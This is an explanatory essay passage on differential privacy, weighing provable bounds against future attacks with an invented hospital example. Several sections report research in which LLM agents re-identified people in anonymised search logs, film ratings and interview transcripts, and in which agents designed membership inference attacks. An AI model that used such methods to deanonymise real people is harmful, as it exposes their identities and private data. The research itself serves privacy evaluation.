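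Most encryption is safe only as long as certain calculations remain too slow, and InstaHide's designers relied on a similar assumption. Differential privacy doesn't need one, though Lowy and colleagues mention a relaxed version, computational differential privacy, that assumes the attacker has limited computing power. The bound holds only if the code is correct, attackers can't predict the noise, and the unit of privacy covers what people want to hide. A data holder can check these conditions before a release, but can't know which attacks will exist in 20 years.

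### Re-identification by language models

In 2006 AOL published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. It withdrew the file within days, but copies had already spread. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of those histories to an AI agent that could search the web, leaving out people who had searched for their own names. The agent named ten users whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The 40 histories all contained repeated clues, such as places and jobs, so the success rate for ordinary users would be lower. But AOL could not have tested its data against such an agent in 2006.

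Ko and colleagues also repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix released in the same year. The attacker knew a few of the target's ratings, with some errors in the stars and dates, and had to find the target among 1,000 users. With eight known ratings, the original method already found 98% of targets. With only two, it found 56% to 60%, while GPT-5 found 79% given only general instructions in plain English. Claude 4.5 found 53%, fewer than the original method.

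Side information can also grow while the published data stay the same. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 interviews with scientists about published work and matched six to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The project in a seventh interview was probably still under review, and Li expects it to be easier to match once the paper appears. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release and that the redaction was only a courtesy. The dataset was still online in January 2026.

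*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) later identified nine of 33 scientists in the same dataset. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reported 43 matches across all 1,250 interviews. The three studies selected interviews differently, so their counts don't show a trend. Nobody has a list of true identities to check the matches against.

Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people to get reliable figures. The five best model configurations identified the person in 47% to 48% of them. In a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had identified, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. Some of that difference must come from comparing a small model with one from a stronger class. Masking names and other identifying entities didn't help much, since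 at least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a time span. All these people had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, which makes them easier to find than most.

The biggest change may be the cost of an attack. Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. For $1 to $4 per person, an agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but might have needed hours for each person. In a larger test that matched LinkedIn profiles with 89,000 forum accounts, the new method found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix attack.

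Language models can also invent attacks on other models. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) had AI agents design, program and test up to 100 ways of scoring membership for each target. Against a language model with 7 billion parameters, the existing attack found 2.0% of the scientific papers in the training data at a false positive rate of 1%, and the agents' best attack found 9.2%. For computer code and a smaller model, the share found rose from 2.2% to 13.4%. In some tests on image-and-text models, the agents found no improvement at that false positive rate.

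The researchers in these studies attacked text or ratings without names, and models for which they reported no differential privacy. The results therefore support the premise that attackers improve, but they don't show how much a differentially private release would leak.

### Expected exposure in an invented example

Suppose a hospital wants to publish a model trained on one record from each of 10,000 patients. It can publish a version without a provable bound or one with pure differential privacy (delta is zero). For simplicity, assume that today's best attack finds 2% of the patients at an FPR of 1%, whichever version the hospital publishes. All the numbers are invented, except the limits that follow from the definition of differential privacy.

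Now suppose somebody finds the strongest attack that the mathematics allows. Without a bound, it might find every patient. With one, the TPR can't exceed the smaller of these two values:

e^ε × FPR and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR)

At an FPR of 1%, the limit is 7.4% at an epsilon of 2, 54.6% at 4 and 99.97% at 8. If p is the probability that such an attack appears while the data are still sensitive, then

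expected exposure = (1 − p) × 2% + p × limit

The table shows how many of the 10,000 patients the hospital should expect attackers to find:

| Probability of a strong attack | No bound | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 298 | 298 | 253 | 205 |
| 10% | 1,180 | 1,180 | 726 | 254 |
| 50% | 5,100 | 5,098 | 2,830 | 469 |

At an epsilon of 2, the bound is valuable even if a strong attack is unlikely and the hospital doesn't know its exact probability. The bound prevents about 93 expected exposures if that probability is 1%, and 926 if it is 10%. The attack doesn't have to be extraordinary either, since the one that Tran and colleagues' agents found already exceeds 7.4%.

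At an epsilon of 8, the argument no longer works. Even if a strong attack is certain to appear, the bound protects only about three of the 10,000 patients. The limit already reaches 99% at an epsilon of ln 99, or about 4.6. Noise at an epsilon of 8 might still defeat the future attack, but the evidence would have to come from tests, which the hospital was trying not to depend on.

The cut-off depends on the attacker. If an attacker can tolerate wrongly flagging only one in 100,000 people who aren't in the dataset, an epsilon of 8 limits the true positive rate to 3%. That limit would matter to a blackmailer who must be nearly certain before approaching anyone, but not to an insurer satisfied with a list of likely patients.

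Repeated releases can also weaken the protection. If the hospital trains a new model on the same patients every year at an epsilon of 2, simple addition gives a total epsilon of 8 after four years. The hospital should therefore set its budget for the whole series before publishing the first model.

### Finite budgets and repairs

The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, who writes the blog Ted is writing things, would still choose a large budget over an infinite one. Organisations that reject a large epsilon usually publish the data anyway, using a heuristic protection such as k-anonymity, which has no finite epsilon. John Abowd, the Census Bureau's former chief scientist, told Desfontaines that the first step is to make the privacy loss finite, and that lowering it comes afterwards.

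Taken literally, this argument proves very little, because even a budget of a billion is finite. It is more convincing as practical advice, because adding noise has protected well against known attacks even at large budgets, and an organisation that tracks its privacy loss can look for ways to reduce it.

Desfontaines also argues that a weak differentially private system is easier to repair than a weak k-anonymous one. If an attack succeeds at an epsilon of 20, the operator can lower epsilon until the provable bound limits the attack. With k-anonymity, raising k from 20 to 30 may not weaken an attack that subtracts one published total from another, so the operator may have to redesign the whole system.

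Being able to repair a method after an attack is found helps a service that publishes new results every month, such as LinkedIn's analytics. It doesn't help people whose data are in a model that others have already downloaded. Releasing a repaired version trained on the same people adds to their total privacy loss, because an attacker can use both models. Repair therefore does little about the risk that future attackers pose to past releases.

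### The burden of proof

Cyffers objects that critics of differential privacy hold it to a stricter standard than its alternatives. Developers can call a heuristic method private until somebody breaks it. Each method may need a different attack, and researchers gain little from finding one. Even a successful attack may not end the privacy claims, and Cyffers says that InstaHide's continued after its images were reconstructed. Cyffers would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims privacy without using differential privacy.

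In another post on the blog Ted is writing things, Desfontaines makes a similar comparison with cryptography, where experts don't take a new encryption protocol seriously unless its designers define the attacker and analyse the security. Desfontaines thinks developers should explain why they can do without differential privacy, but doesn't insist on it for every system.

It seems fair to expect developers of heuristic defenses to justify their privacy claims with tests, because they know how their system works and benefit from releasing it, while the people in the data usually can't test it. A developer who uses an epsilon of 50 should face the same demand, because the proof guarantees almost nothing at that level.

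### Bounds that rule out almost nothing

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, think that having to test each release for leaks undermines the main reason for using differential privacy, since a provable guarantee was supposed to make such tests unnecessary. In their view, small budgets make most detailed data useless and large ones make the guarantee meaningless, so the data holder has to run the tests anyway. They add that most practical deployments use large budgets and skip the tests.

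The hospital example supports them at an epsilon of 8. *Stolen Memories* (2019) describes an attack that uses the internal workings of differentially private models, and concludes that the practical benefits of a large epsilon "cannot be taken for granted". Later tests by Aerni and colleagues were more favourable, with DP-SGD beating the heuristic defences even when its bound was meaningless. However, the attack on Urania found little at an epsilon of 25 and much more at 50.

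At an epsilon of 0.1, an attacker's suspicion of 10% can't rise above 10.9%, whatever the attack. The hospital wouldn't need a test to know that the remaining risk is small, though a test could still reveal a mistake in the code. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez therefore go too far when they argue that any epsilon above zero requires a test because only zero gives perfect secrecy.

They prefer a form of k-anonymity that limits the probability of linking a record to the right person to 1/k. A limit of one in 20 is much easier to explain than an epsilon. But to achieve it without losing too much accuracy, the data holder has to predict which facts an attacker could use to recognise someone. That is difficult, because in Wen and Li's interviews a few ordinary phrases were often enough. The holder could instead treat every fact as a possible clue, but that would make the data less useful. As Domingo-Ferrer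 and Sánchez acknowledge, k-anonymity also lacks useful composition, so it is a poor defence against an attacker who collects data for years.

### Harm from lost accuracy

A strict budget can also hurt patients, because a heart-risk model that guesses at random is useless to them. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that an epsilon below 1 typically reduces complex health-risk prediction to random guessing. It settles on an epsilon of about 13.4 and cites the large budgets of Apple and the Census Bureau as precedents, but common use doesn't show that a large budget is safe.

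Differential privacy often reduces accuracy most for small groups, as it did for the tumour model trained on 131 liver scans. Patients with rare conditions are also among the easiest for an attacker to recognise. They therefore have more to lose than most patients from either keeping or dropping the bound, and averages across all patients can hide both harms.

In the hospital example, the bound at an epsilon of 2 prevents about 9,260 × p expected exposures, where p is the probability of a strong attack. If the hospital considers the loss of accuracy as bad as exposing 100 patients, the bound is worthwhile when p is above 1.1%. If it considers the loss as bad as exposing 2,000, p has to be above 22%. This is a rough comparison, because nobody can measure these harms exactly and missing a tumour is a different kind of harm from revealing a diagnosis. But to make the comparison, the hospital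 has to state how much accuracy it would give up and why.

A provable guarantee would be easier to justify if it reduced accuracy less. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez suggest individual differential privacy, which compares only the actual dataset with its neighbours, rather than every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. This usually requires less noise, but the guarantee for one person no longer extends to groups in the usual way. That could matter to a family whose members all have the same genetic condition.

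### False assurance

A weak guarantee can be worse than none if it persuades people to share data they would otherwise have kept private. Cyffers calls deployments with such guarantees "privacy-washing". The term "differentially private" applies to both an epsilon of 0.1 and one of 50, and few patients know that the second guarantee is much weaker.

The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* would also disclose the noise method, its settings, how the system is deployed and how useful the output remains. An auditor needs those details, but most patients would learn more from one plain sentence about the risk. For an epsilon of 8 and a delta of zero, it could read: "Someone who is 10% sure you are in this data could become 99.7% sure." A hospital unwilling to publish that sentence shouldn't use the guarantee to reassure people.

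Developers can also report what they have proved separately from what they have only measured, so users know that a new attack could make the reassuring measurements obsolete.

### Access controls and shorter retention

The possibility of better attacks in the future is a much weaker reason to keep a provable bound if the data holder can withdraw the output. A hospital that lets a few approved researchers query its model on a secure server can shut the server down when a better attack appears. Desfontaines's concession about Clio rested partly on such controls.

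The length of time matters as well. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a strong attack has a 2% chance of appearing each year. The probability that one appears within n years is

p = 1 − 0.98^n

This is 2% after one year, 18% after ten and 77% over the 72 years for which US census answers stay confidential. If the hospital offers its model without a bound but deletes every copy after a year, the expected number of exposed patients is 396. For a public model over ten years, the expected number is about 1,160 with an epsilon of 4 and about 300 with an epsilon of 2. In this case, deleting the model early therefore protects patients better than a moderate bound with an epsilon of 4, and it might not reduce accuracy.

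But these controls depend on people following them. An employee can copy the model, a hacker can steal it, or new managers can decide to open it to outsiders, as Anthropic later did with some of Clio's output. A provable bound still holds no matter who gets the output. If the hospital expects to share the model more widely, it should choose the budget for that wider audience now, because it can't add noise to copies that others already have.

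### Tasks that need the protected fact

Sometimes no privacy budget can work because the system's purpose is to reveal the information that differential privacy would hide. Cyffers gives the examples of surveillance and systems that single out individuals. A fraud detector has to flag particular accounts, and a hospital alert has to tell the doctor about a particular patient's result. Enough noise to hide whether that patient's result was abnormal would also make the alert useless.

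Cyffers includes predicting which advertisement a person will click among these tasks, but that example is less clear. A model can learn from many people that runners tend to click on shoe advertisements, then predict the same for a runner who was never in the data. Differential privacy allows this, just as it allows the conclusion about Alice's lungs. The conflict arises when a good prediction depends on the person's own past clicks. The company can then keep that history on the user's device or restrict who sees it, but it shouldn't claim that the prediction hides those clicks, since the prediction is meant to reveal them.
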